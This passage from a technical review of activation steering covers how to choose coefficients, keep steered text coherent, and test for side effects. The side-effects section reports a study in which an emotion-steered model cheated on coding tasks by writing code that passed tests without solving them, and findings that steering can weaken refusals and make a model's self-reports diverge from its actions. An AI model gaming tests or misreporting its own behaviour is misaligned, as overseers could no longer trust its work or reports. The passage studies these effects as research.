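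In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found such plateaus in six models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They rotated activations at an early layer towards a chosen direction and measured the change near the end of the network. The models damped changes towards steering vectors less than changes towards other directions. In one example, vectors for wealth and gender produced a larger response than random directions. To get the same response from a mixture of two such vectors, the activations had to move further than for either alone. But by the paper's fitted formula, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions requires moving only about 5% further.

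This doesn't yet explain why steering would need a coefficient above 1. The positive examples lie, on average, one v away from the negative ones, and the model treats the two groups differently, so the boundary is normally somewhere between them. For a larger coefficient to be needed, damping would have to affect the artificial push more than the natural difference, or the boundary would have to lie further out for the user's prompt than for the examples. The experiments also kept the length of each activation constant, which steering doesn't, and used short fragments of web text.

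A response curve can start flat even without damping. If a behaviour has a starting probability of 0.01% and the contrast adds 3 units of log-odds, coefficients of 1, 2 and 3 give probabilities of 0.2%, 4% and 45%. Someone who sampled twenty answers at each coefficient would probably see the behaviour in none of them, then perhaps one, then nine, and might conclude that the steering had no effect until it passed a threshold. But the log-odds would rise in a straight line throughout, whereas with real damping they would also be flat at first.

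Another source of evidence is self-repair, in which a network compensates after researchers delete one of its components. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews several cases, including one in which later layers of Chinchilla 7B made up for the loss of an earlier one. These cases show that later layers can compensate, but not that they do so under steering, which adds something rather than removing something the model normally has.

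Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat the problem as engineers treat a thermostat. In their account, steering at every layer corrects the remaining distance to the target in proportion to its size, while the layers themselves keep pushing the activation off course. A simple version is

new error = (1 − K) × old error + w

where K is the strength of the correction and w is the disturbance added at each layer. The error settles at w/K and never reaches zero. With w = 0.2, it settles at 0.2 for K = 1 and at 0.13 for K = 1.5, so a strength above 1 does get closer. But above 1 the activation also overshoots from one layer to the next, and above 2 the swings grow without limit. Nguyen and colleagues saw an error that levelled off above zero in Qwen2.5-3B and in an untrained network of 150 layers. Their account fits steering that corrects at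 each layer, and says much less about a single push at one layer.

Large models sometimes resist steering more openly. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) steered models towards subjects unrelated to the question, such as body positions during an explanation of probability. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes broke off with a phrase like "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better answer while still being steered. It did so in 3.8% of steered responses, compared with fewer than 1% for four smaller models. Recoveries were most frequent at intermediate strengths, because stronger steering made the text too repetitive for the model to recover.

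Most of these vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, but contrastive vectors gave a similar rate of 3.6%. Even so, a rate of about one response in 26 is too low to change the best coefficient much, and users normally steer towards something that suits the prompt. The count also leaves out any resistance that doesn't appear in the model's text.

### Normalisation

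Before each attention or feed-forward step, a language model rescales the activation to a roughly fixed length. What the step receives depends on the direction of h + αv and hardly at all on its length. Suppose that h is perpendicular to v and four times as long:

| α | Share of the rescaled activation along v | Share along h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
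| 8 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

The squares of the two shares add up to 1, not the shares themselves. Raising the coefficient from 1 to 2 nearly doubles the share along v. Tripling the share from its value at 1 requires a coefficient of 4.2, quadrupling it requires 16, and no coefficient can make it five times as large.

Normalisation alone can't make a coefficient of 1 too small, because the positive examples go through the same rescaling. But it does mean that strengthening the effect beyond that point takes a disproportionately larger coefficient. If the later steps need three times the usual amount of v for some other reason, the user must set the coefficient to 4.2 rather than 3. The share that carries the prompt then falls from 0.97 at a coefficient of 1 to about 0.69. If the table continued to ever larger coefficients, this share would approach zero, giving the prompt-independent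 output that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive.

### Does the vector point the wrong way?

When the steering vector is an unscaled difference of means, slight misalignment does not explain large coefficients. The popular argument is that only part of each unit of a misaligned vector goes towards the behaviour, so the user has to add more units.

For any unit vector u in activation space, the average difference between the two sets along u is μ₊·u − μ₋·u, which equals v·u. Adding v once moves an activation along u by the same amount. This holds for whichever direction the later layers actually use for the behaviour, so a coefficient of 1 adds the full average difference along that direction, whatever angle v makes with it.

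For example, suppose the behaviour depends only on the first of two numbers, and the second tracks text length. The positive examples are higher by 4 on the first and, because they happen to be longer, by 3 on the second. Then v = (4, 3), which is about 37 degrees off the true direction, u. Adding v once still adds all 4 units of the behaviour, but it also adds 3 unwanted units of text length. Random error in v likewise adds unwanted movement in other directions but, on average, doesn't reduce the movement along u.

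Misalignment should therefore lower the best coefficient, if anything, because the unwanted part grows along with the wanted part and the text may break down sooner. Anderson and colleagues deliberately rotated a vector by inserting outliers among the activations. Steering weakened as the angle increased, with large variation between runs, and they conclude that it works within a cone of directions. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) drew about 90% of the examples from one topic. A vector built from class averages then had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic's direction, and its steering score fell by 46%. Neither result suggests that a larger coefficient would have helped.

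Im and Li (2025) also prove, in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, that of all fixed vectors one could add to the negative examples, the mean difference minimizes the average squared distance to their positive partners. This theorem concerns distances between activations, so it doesn't establish which coefficient gives the best text, but it does confirm that the unscaled vector already has the right length for matching the examples. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) starts from the same expectation for prompts like those that produced the vector.

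The popular explanation is right about rescaled vectors. If (4, 3) is shortened from length 5 to length 4, the length of the true difference, each unit of the coefficient adds only 3.2 along the true direction, so the required coefficient is 1.25. In general, a vector rescaled to the length of the true difference needs a coefficient of 1 divided by the cosine of the angle between them. The 2024 study rescaled vectors from different kinds of prompt to a common length to compare them fairly, and such vectors lose strength when misaligned.

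The best coefficient can also exceed 1 simply because the vector is too short. Some researchers train a classifier to separate the two sets and steer along its direction, setting the vector's length to the standard deviation of the activations along that direction. In the earlier example, with means 8 apart and a standard deviation of 2 within each class, the standard deviation of both classes together is about 4.5, so a classifier vector with exactly the right direction needs a coefficient of about 1.8 to cover the gap. Im and Li show such a case, where the direction is nearly perfect but the vector is much too short. Methods based on principal components, which find the direction of greatest variation, produce vectors of length 1 and would need a coefficient of 8 in the same example.

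The argument about misalignment is limited because it concerns averages along straight lines. If the behaviour appears only when two features occur together, adding the mean difference can supply the average amount of each and still fail to produce the combination. A vector at a better angle wouldn't fix this, because the linear assumption itself is wrong in this case.

### Which explanations make a larger coefficient safe?

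Suppose a sweep finds that the best coefficient is 2.5, and the user is considering 3.5. If 2.5 is best because the vector is too short, whether from dilution or from rescaling, then 2.5 only restores the genuine difference and is about as safe as a coefficient of 1 with a good vector. But 3.5 goes 40% past the genuine difference, so it is about as risky as a coefficient of 1.4 with a good vector.

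When a behaviour is unlikely, the user can plot its log-odds at two or three coefficients and extend the line to predict the next point. The findings of Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such predictions can be accurate for coefficients up to 1.5 or 3. But the line doesn't show where the linear trend will end, and it predicts only the target behaviour, not the damage to the model's predictions, which rose more than tenfold between coefficients of 1 and 2 in the worked example.

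The other explanations don't justify extrapolating in this way. If the steered tokens are compensating for unsteered ones, their activations have to go beyond those of any positive example while the neighbouring prompt tokens show no sign of the behaviour, and that combination may be new to the model. If later layers are damping the steering effect, the layers before them still receive all of it, and behaviour that has barely changed so far may change sharply at the next increase in the coefficient. Normalisation guarantees that the effect will level off and that the prompt will eventually stop influencing the output.

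A large best coefficient can have more than one cause. If dilution shortens a vector to 40% of its length, and the prompt would need a coefficient of 2 even with a clean vector, the best coefficient is 5. A factor of 2.5 makes up for the dilution and is harmless, and the remaining factor of 2 is real extrapolation beyond the examples. The sweep gives only the combined coefficient of 5, but plotting the positions of the individual positive examples can show how much of it is due to dilution.

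## Checking that the text stays coherent

As the coefficient rises, a steered model may drift off the question, make grammatical errors, switch languages, repeat a phrase endlessly or produce strings of unrelated words. These failures often don't show up in the score for the target behaviour.

### How a large push damages text

An activation carries information about the prompt, such as its topic, its grammar and what the user asked for. Steering leaves this information in place, but after normalisation it makes up a smaller share of the activation as α grows. In the earlier example, where the activation was four times as long as v and at right angles to it, a coefficient of 4 turns the activation by 45 degrees and makes it 41% longer, while a coefficient of 8 turns it by 63 degrees and more than doubles its length.

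During training, the later layers received only activations that the earlier layers produced from text, never one rotated by 63 degrees, so there is no reason to expect sensible output from such an activation. Errors also build up, because the model computes each new token from the text so far, including any odd tokens it has already produced.

The same coefficient can turn two tokens' activations by different angles if their lengths differ. A push of 50 units at right angles turns an activation of length 150 by 18 degrees, but one of length 50 by 45 degrees. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured how much activation lengths vary at the last prompt token, three quarters of the way through each model. The standard deviation was 6% to 9% of the mean in six Llama and Qwen models, but 53% in Gemma 2 9B.

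### Separating angle from length

Aparin and Gaintseva then tested whether changing an activation's angle or changing its length causes the damage. They used seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and vectors for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Simple classifiers detected these concepts about as well from an activation's direction alone as from the whole activation, but did little better than chance from its length alone.

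For the main test, they turned each token's activation towards the steering vector until the cosine similarity between them reached a set value. They either kept the activation's original length or multiplied it by a fixed factor. The perplexity columns show the steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia passages, divided by the unsteered model's. The angles are calculated on the assumption that the activation starts at right angles to the vector.

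| Cosine similarity reached | Angle turned | Gain in target score, original length | Perplexity ratio, original length | Perplexity ratio, 1.2 times the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 1.6 points | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 17° | 6.0 points | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 30° | 6.7 points | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 44° | 3.5 points | 152 | 83.5 |

Going from 0.3 to 0.5 raised the target score by less than one point and the perplexity ratio from 1.7 to 8. At 0.7 the target score also fell. Extra length barely changed the perplexity ratio at small angles but nearly halved it at the largest angle. It changed the target score by less than two points at every angle.

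Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for the rest of the context. At a fixed length, turning an activation to a cosine similarity of 0.7 with v shrinks the part at right angles to v to 71% of its former size. Lengthening the activation by a factor of 1.2 brings that part back to 86%. This explanation is incomplete, because each later step rescales its input and so receives the same mixture at either length. Alternatively, poor results from later layers may do less harm because the layers add them to a longer running sum. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

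The activation's length also mattered less in ordinary steering, where every token receives the same αv. Restoring the original length after adding the vector hardly changed perplexity or the target score, so the main concern in ordinary steering is the angle.

### The validity-decay account

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, proposed a formula for how the target behaviour and the quality of the text change together. They assume that activations from ordinary text lie on or near a thin region of activation space, called a manifold, and that the later layers become less reliable as steering moves an activation away from it. They call this reliability validity. For positive coefficients, it is

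V(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p)

where α₀ is the coefficient at which the steered activation is closest to the manifold, L sets how far it can move before validity falls much, and p sets how steep the fall is. Validity then multiplies the effect of steering:

log-odds of the target behaviour = (s + αm)·V(α) + b

log-odds of a usable answer = u·V(α) + c

Here m is the amount each unit of α adds, s is the prompt's own contribution, u is the starting contribution to usability, and b and c are constants. While V stays near 1, the first formula gives the straight line that Bigelow and colleagues found. The second formula has no αm term because Xu and colleagues assume that the steering vector doesn't itself point towards better or worse text.

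Take the earlier prompt with odds of 1 to 99, so s = −4.6 and m = 3. Let α₀ = 0, L = 9, p = 1, b = 0, u = 6 and c = −2:

| α | Validity | Target behaviour | Usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1% | 98% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 19% | 97% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 72% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 90% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.36 | 93% | 54% |
| 6 | 0.20 | 94% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.08 | 89% | 18% |

As the steering coefficient rises from 4 to 6, the target behaviour hardly changes, but the chance of a usable answer falls from 54% to 31%. A user who measured only the target behaviour would miss this drop.

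To test the formulas, Xu and colleagues used pairs of answers to the same question, one showing the target behaviour and the other its opposite. They measured the behaviour by the difference in log-probability between the two answers, and usability by their combined probability. On Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the log-odds of the behaviour rose linearly with the coefficient, then levelled off. Usability peaked near a coefficient of zero and declined on both sides. For difference-of-means vectors, the fitted curves had an average R² of 0.97 or 0.98.

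These fits are weaker evidence than they look. The first formula has six adjustable numbers for positive coefficients alone, enough to follow most curves that rise smoothly and level off. Xu and colleagues fitted it to the whole sweep and refitted it for held-out questions, so the high R² doesn't show that results at small coefficients predict those at large ones. They also used the output to infer the distance from the manifold instead of measuring it. Their measure of usability counts a third answer as a failure, even if it is well written.

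### How chemists recognise an unfamiliar sample

Chemists measure such distances when they calibrate with spectra. To estimate the protein in wheat, for instance, an instrument records how much light a sample absorbs at hundreds of wavelengths. A new sample may absorb a normal amount at each wavelength and still have a spectrum unlike that of any calibration sample. Chemists therefore find the few directions in which the calibration samples vary most, called principal components, and measure how unusual the new sample is both along those directions and outside them.

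The Mahalanobis distance D measures how unusual it is within them. If cᵢ is the sample's coordinate along direction i, counted from the mean, and λᵢ is the variance of the calibration samples along that direction, then

D² = c₁²/λ₁ + c₂²/λ₂ + … + c_k²/λ_k

A deviation counts for more in a direction where the calibration samples vary little.

For two directions that aren't principal components and have a correlation of ρ, the equivalent formula is

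D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²)/(1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the deviations from the mean in standard deviations. Return to the earlier activation with a projection of 12 and a value of −1 in a second direction, one standard deviation from the positive examples' mean in each. A coefficient of 0.75 would bring a neutral prompt there from (6, −1), to position 1.25 on the coefficient scale, short of the 95th percentile at 1.41. But if the two directions have a correlation of 0.9, the combination gives

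D² = (1 + 1.8 + 1)/0.19 = 20

An activation at (12, 1) has a D² of only about 1.1. If the examples follow a two-dimensional bell curve, about one in 22,000 would have a D² of 20 or more.

Leverage expresses the same distance as the influence that a sample at that point would have on the fitted calibration. For n calibration samples,

leverage = 1/n + D²/(n − 1)

*Extrapolation Control Metrics* (2021), documentation for the statistics program JMP, gives two default rules for models fitted by least squares. The first treats a prediction as an extrapolation if its leverage exceeds the largest in the data, and the second if it exceeds three times the average. With 250 examples and a fit that has an intercept and two slopes, the average leverage is 3/250 = 0.012. The activation at (12, −1) has a leverage of 0.084, more than three times the average, so the second rule flags it.

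Neither D nor leverage can detect anything outside the fitted directions. The residual distance covers the rest:

Q = ‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the closest point to h that one can reach from the mean by moving only along the fitted directions. Suppose the examples have a standard deviation of 0.1 in a third direction, which the chemist left out because it varied so little. A sample with a value of 3 there has a Q of 9, compared with a typical 0.01, while its D is unaffected.

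### Applying the tests to steered activations

The researcher first needs a reference set of unsteered activations, recorded at the layer and kind of token where the vector will be added. For checking coherence, including ordinary prompts of the kind the researcher intends to steer is more useful than using positive examples alone, because the model can handle an activation well even when it doesn't resemble the positive examples.

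A set of 250 activations, each with 4,096 numbers, varies in at most 249 directions. The researcher therefore has to keep fewer than 249 directions or use a regularised estimate of the variances and correlations, as JMP does for models other than least squares.

The limits should come from unsteered activations that were not used in the fit. If the data are normally distributed and the researcher keeps 50 directions, the average D² is about 50 for the 250 fitted activations and 63 for new ones. With 200 directions, it is about 199 for the fitted activations and 1,040 for new ones, so a limit based on the fitted activations would flag ordinary text.

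The researcher then computes D² and Q at each coefficient in the sweep and compares them with a threshold such as the 99th percentile for held-out activations. At the steered layer, both follow directly from α and the starting activation. For example, a coefficient of 3 moved the neutral prompt ten standard deviations past the positive mean, so its D² relative to the positive examples is at least 100. Repeating the calculation at a later layer, with reference activations from that layer, is more informative because it includes the model's response to the steering. Some steering methods, including the one by Vogels and colleagues, use such a distance to limit the steering strength automatically.

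### Why distance is only a proxy for damage

The results on length show that moving an activation further can do less harm to the text. Suppose an activation starts at right angles to v and ends at a cosine similarity of 0.7. If it keeps its original length, it moves by 0.76 times that length. If it also becomes 1.2 times as long, it moves by 0.85 times its original length, but the average perplexity ratio in the experiment was lower, at 83.5 instead of 152.

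Mahalanobis distance can also give the wrong ranking. In a smaller experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva kept the length and cosine similarity fixed and rotated the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Perplexity rose by 15% to 21% for random directions and by 32% to 43% for principal components. Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, so it gives less weight to changes along principal components, even though those changes raised perplexity more here. Only two runs used each kind of direction, so the comparison is tentative.

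Moving the activations further from their starting point can even improve the text. Herbster and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt that made it dismissive, then steered it towards compassion with a fixed coefficient. They measured how predictable the steered replies were under the unsteered model with a compassionate system prompt. The replies were most predictable near the best coefficient rather than at the smallest one, although larger coefficients moved the activations further.

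A large change in one direction may have little effect on the later layers while a small change in another has a strong effect, and D and Q contain no information about those layers. It is therefore worth reading the output at a coefficient before trusting it, even if the distance is small, and especially if it is large.

### What each measure of coherence misses

Researchers use perplexity in two ways. The first is to test how well the steered model predicts ordinary text, as in the experiments on angle and length. This shows damage to the model's predictions, but the model always predicts from text that a person wrote, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. The second is to have the unsteered model score what the steered model wrote. This measures the text itself but can give repetitive text a good score, because repetition is easy to predict. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens,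 with probabilities of 0.1 for the first 20 and 0.95 for the other 180, which repeat one phrase. Its perplexity is 1.3, far better than the 10 that a normal answer would get if every token had a probability of 0.1.

Repetition counts detect loops in the text. A common count is the share of four-word sequences that have appeared before. Some repetition is normal, and it grows with the length of a conversation, so the count should be compared with a baseline from unsteered text. Repetition counts also miss nonsense that doesn't repeat.

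Judge models can detect both loops and nonsense, but their ratings may be too coarse or too lenient. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) rates fluency on a three-point scale whose top rating allows minor issues, so a text can get slightly worse without losing a point. Judges also usually receive one answer at a time. In Herbster and colleagues' five-turn conversations about honesty, steering with a fixed coefficient kept coherence ratings close to the honest baseline's but produced more repetition than their adaptive methods.

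In the same work, a judge gave a high coherence rating to a model whose abilities had suffered. The best fixed coefficient for honesty was 4, which is close to four times the unscaled mean difference because the vector's length was the gap between the two classes. The judge rated coherence at 89 out of 100, against 95 for the unsteered model with an honest prompt. But steering at the selected coefficients lowered scores on all three ability benchmarks, including MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

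Coherence and correctness are only loosely related. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi et al., 2026) tested two Llama models on 171 MMLU questions, with written reasoning, under several kinds of steering and prompting. Across individual answers, rated coherence and accuracy had a correlation of about 0.3. The least coherent answers were right 30% to 35% of the time, and the most coherent were right 70% to 90% of the time. Coherence ratings are therefore useful for identifying collapsed answers, but not for confirming that fluent ones are correct.

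A benchmark with known answers can be scored without a judge. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) checked its judge-based results by comparing the probabilities of two answer letters on questions about common misconceptions. However, this kind of test can miss incoherence because it doesn't examine any text the model generates.

### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

The clearest evidence comes from *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026). Raj steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, giving 56 cases. For each case, Raj chose the coefficient between −2 and 2 that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy by more than 3 percentage points on any of three multiple-choice tests. The drop had to stay within this limit even at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval.

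At the chosen coefficients, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that require written working, fell by an average of 10 points. The GSM8K average is very uncertain, because Raj used only 64 problems and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Some of these settings also failed the multiple-choice limit on new questions, which 44 of the 55 nonzero coefficients passed. Overfitting to the first set of questions may explain part of the gap.

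A more obvious failure appeared in the free-text answers, some of which Llama 3.1 8B still hadn't finished after 4,096 tokens. Raj tested 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, and this happened on 7 of the 24 when steering away from refusal and on 5 of the 24 when steering towards hallucination. Raj removed these prompts before the judge rated the rest, so the ratings leave out the worst failures.

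Multiple-choice answers are too short for much damage from steering to build up. Suppose steering gives each token a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer. A one-token answer then has a 99.9% chance of being unharmed, but a 500-token answer has only a 61% chance. If the steered model will be used for free text, the test should therefore use answers as long as the ones it will write, and count any answer that never ends as a failure.

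Steering tended to do more damage when the added vector was large relative to the activations. Raj measured this by dividing the vector's length by the average length of the unsteered activations at that layer. Across the 56 cases, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the damage to predictions on Wikipedia text and 0.57 with the loss on GSM8K.

Coherence also depends on the language of the prompts. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods, most of them forms of activation steering, on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish instead of English. The target concept often still appeared, but relevance and fluency declined further than with English prompts. A coefficient that gives coherent English may therefore be too large for another language.

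### Do larger models tolerate more steering?

Sprejer and colleagues found that steering did less damage to the larger of their two models. They used Auto Steer, a tool that compares contrast examples and adjusts selected features of a sparse autoencoder. On a five-point scale, average coherence fell from 4.57 to 2.24 on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 4.95 to 3.89 on Llama 3.3 70B. Accuracy fell by 18 points on the smaller model and 12 on the larger. The target behaviour rose by about half a point on both, so weaker steering alone doesn't explain the larger model's smaller losses.

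Aparin and Gaintseva's results suggest the opposite. At a cosine similarity of 0.5 and the original length, the perplexity ratio was 19 for their 70-billion-parameter model and averaged 8 across all seven models. At 0.7, the figures were 453 and 152. At 0.1, they were almost the same.

The choice of measure may account for part of the disagreement. A larger model usually starts with a lower perplexity, so the same perplexity after steering gives a higher ratio. If steering raised perplexity to 800 on two models that began at 8 and 4, the ratios would be 100 and 200. The interventions also differ. Auto Steer sets its own strengths, while Aparin and Gaintseva turned every model's activations to the same cosine similarity. Each comparison includes only one model with 70 billion parameters.

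A coefficient that is safe on a small model may be too large or needlessly cautious on a bigger one. Hao and colleagues found that the target behaviour kept increasing up to a higher coefficient on a larger Llama model than on a smaller one, but this could be because the larger model's activations had larger norms relative to the steering vector. *What Can We Actually Steer?* cites a finding by Soo and colleagues that steering effectiveness varies non-linearly with model size.

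## Checking for side effects that the target score does not show

Steering can make a model less honest, less careful or less capable even when its text is fluent and shows the target behaviour. Scores for the target behaviour and for coherence don't measure these changes, so researchers have to test for them separately.

### Fluent text, worse decisions

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) gives an example. Researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with emotion vectors while it worked on programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. Adding the "desperate" vector made the model more likely to cheat by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Subtracting the "calm" vector also increased cheating, but the model's reasoning contained outbursts in capital letters. With the "desperate" vector, the reasoning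 was sometimes composed and methodical, so a judge rating fluency or tone would have found nothing wrong.

Smaller side effects are common. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time. The prompts included coding problems, upset customers and borderline requests. A judge model scored every answer for 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers used five coefficients for each vector, all within a range where the text wasn't too repetitive and its perplexity under the unsteered model rose by no more than 20%.

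Even within this fluent range, steering one behaviour changed an average of 22 to 33 others, depending on the model. Between the lowest and highest coefficients, the median detected change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and 7% to 23% of detected changes exceeded half a point. On the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, the largest side effect came from a vector for explaining policies clearly, which raised the initiative score by 1.09 points. Random vectors changed the scores by about 0.007 points in a small control test.

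The side effects were often asymmetric. One model disclosed uncertainty more when steered towards thoroughness, but became less thorough when steered towards disclosing uncertainty. Cosine similarity can't predict both effects, because it is the same in both directions. The best version of this measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Similarity to the refusal vector didn't predict the effect on refusals either. This matters because, as Ong and colleagues note, earlier studies found that steering a model for harmless purposes, such as changing its style, can weaken its refusal of harmful requests.

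These results depend heavily on the judge model. A second judge ranked the answers similarly. But one of the researchers also corrected ratings that a language model had drafted for 15 behaviours, and the corrected ratings met the preset standard for agreement with the judge on only four.

### What else the vector carries

A difference of means contains every average difference between the two sets of examples. If the positive answers are longer, warmer or more often about medicine, the steering vector also pushes in those directions. In the earlier example, v = (4, 3) carried 4 units of the behaviour and 3 of text length. A coefficient of 3 adds 12 units of the behaviour and 9 of length.

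Chemists call a related problem interference, where another substance adds to the signal and makes the reading too high. Steering with a confounded vector is like spiking a sample from an impure bottle. If the bottle contains three parts impurity to four parts drug, every addition contains both in that ratio, however much is added.

The choice of negative examples can add the same unintended component to several vectors. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) made vectors for four values that an answer about climate change might emphasise, including social justice and duties to future generations. They took positive activations from prompts that gave the model a persona holding the value, and negative activations from neutral prompts. All four vectors therefore shared a large component, which the researchers interpret as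 opinionatedness. On Llama 3.2 3B, the vectors for social justice and future generations had a cosine similarity of 0.87, so adding one to an activation moves it 87% as far in the direction of the other.

A different negative set can remove such a component. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, the full paper behind the Anthropic experiments, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They subtracted the average activation over all the emotions from the average for each one, which cancels whatever emotional stories have in common. To reduce the remaining influences unrelated to emotion, they also removed from each vector the main directions in which activations varied on emotionally neutral text.

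Confounds can also account for much of the target effect. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, made vectors from instructions to take or avoid risks in simple games. One instruction was to flip as many cards as possible, which involves a large number as well as a large risk. After the researchers removed twelve directions associated with quantities, task wording, answer format and similar cues, only 32% of the vectors' effect on the model's choices remained. Some of the lost effect may have been a real effect on risk-taking, since choosing larger quantities is part of taking risks in these games.

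### A side effect too small to detect

Suppose that an unsteered model makes a false claim in 2% of its answers and uses a bulleted list in half of them. Suppose also that each unit of α, applied to the same steering vector, adds 1 to the log-odds of each behavior.

| α | False claims | Bulleted lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 73% |
| 2 | 13.1% | 88% |
| 3 | 29.1% | 95% |

A researcher who checks 100 answers at each coefficient should expect about two false claims at coefficient 0 and five at coefficient 1. That gap is about 1.2 standard errors, so the researcher would probably conclude that steering had no effect on honesty. At coefficient 3, the expected gap from coefficient 0 is 27 percentage points, or nearly six standard errors. The researcher would need about 510 answers at each coefficient to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at coefficient 1.

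Neither side effect grows in proportion to the coefficient. Tripling α from 1 to 3 multiplies the increase in false claims by about eight, but only doubles the increase in bulleted lists, which are already close to their maximum. A user who measured both increases at α = 1 and multiplied them by three would predict far too few false claims and a bulleted-list rate above 100%.

### How damage grows with the coefficient

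Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define damage in a way that makes it grow with the square of the coefficient. If f is the direction of some feature the user didn't intend to change, moving an activation from h to x changes its component along f by f·(x − h). Collateral damage is the average square of this change over all such features:

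damage = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

The matrix Σ sets how much movement in each direction counts. The researchers estimate it from activations on ordinary text, so movement along directions that the model uses heavily counts more. This weighting is the opposite of the one in Mahalanobis distance, and it fits Aparin and Gaintseva's results for rotated activations better.

In plain steering, x − h = αv, so the damage is α² × vᵀΣv. Tripling the coefficient therefore triples the movement along each feature but multiplies the damage by nine. We have to measure the model's abilities to know whether they decline at the same rate.

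On Qwen2.5-14B, the damage measure's correlation with accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. This is weaker support for the formula than it seems, because the comparison included many steering strengths, and almost any measure that rises with the coefficient will correlate strongly with accuracy if accuracy falls steadily. The loss was large enough to matter on Gemma 2 9B, where plain vector addition reduced performance by 10% to 20% at strengths where it achieved its goal 30% to 40% of the time. The goal was to weaken refusals, so the figures may not carry over to other behaviours.

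Pan and colleagues tried to predict side effects by changing each coefficient slightly in both directions and measuring how four value scores changed on a scale from 0 to 10. The estimated effects were around 0.01, and their standard deviation across questions was about twelve times their mean. The researchers conclude that a linear approximation is accurate only when steering changes the activation by less than 1% of its length, whereas useful steering takes about 15%. However, their scale was too coarse to detect changes that appeared when a judge compared two answers side by side, so some of the noise may come from the scoring.

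The results of Ong and colleagues appear to give more support to a linear fit. Their test rejected a linear response for 12% to 23% of prompts, compared with the 5% expected by chance, and adding a curved term improved the fit only slightly. The two findings are compatible because a line fitted across the whole tested range can summarise the results within it, even if the slope near zero poorly predicts the effect at useful strengths. Neither finding supports extending the line past the largest coefficient tested.

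Side effects can also stay level while the target rises. Pan and colleagues argue that a larger coefficient strengthens the other values in proportion to the target value, because the overlap between the vectors fixes the ratio. But when they tripled the coefficient on Llama 3.2 3B, the steered answer emphasised the target value more than the unsteered one in 74.4% of comparisons, up from 62.5%, while the share for the other values stayed between 63% and 65%. This sweep used only 20 questions. On 200 questions at one strength, the share for the other values was 49.4%, no different from chance, despite the large overlap between the vectors. Overlap is therefore a reason to test for spillover, but it can't replace the test.

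### What the model reports and what it does

Asking the steered model about itself is not enough to check for side effects, as the risk-taking study by Kocielnik and colleagues shows. They gave four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters two questionnaires and two games. In the games, the model turned over cards or pumped up a balloon for a growing reward, at the risk of losing it. The researchers added the same vector at the same strength in the questionnaires and the games, and counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations beyond the average effect of random vectors.

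| Source of the vector | Choices changed | Self-report changed |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of personality or attitude to risk | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 tests | Weakly and inconsistently |
| Instructions for a game | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |

Vectors made from descriptions changed what the models said about risk but not the risks they took, while vectors made from the models' own choices did roughly the reverse. The researchers varied the strength sixteenfold, and the effect of the description vectors on choices stayed within the range of random vectors throughout. Someone who judged a description vector by questionnaire would think it worked, and could raise the coefficient without changing the model's decisions.

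Self-report and behaviour can also move in opposite directions. When the researchers combined a vector that changed choices with a reversed vector that changed self-report, reported and actual risk-taking diverged in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A model could therefore describe itself as more cautious while taking larger risks. The study covers only one trait and single decisions, but Sun and Zhang's forgiveness vector caused a similar split between what the model wrote and how much money it sent.

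### Behaviours that reverse

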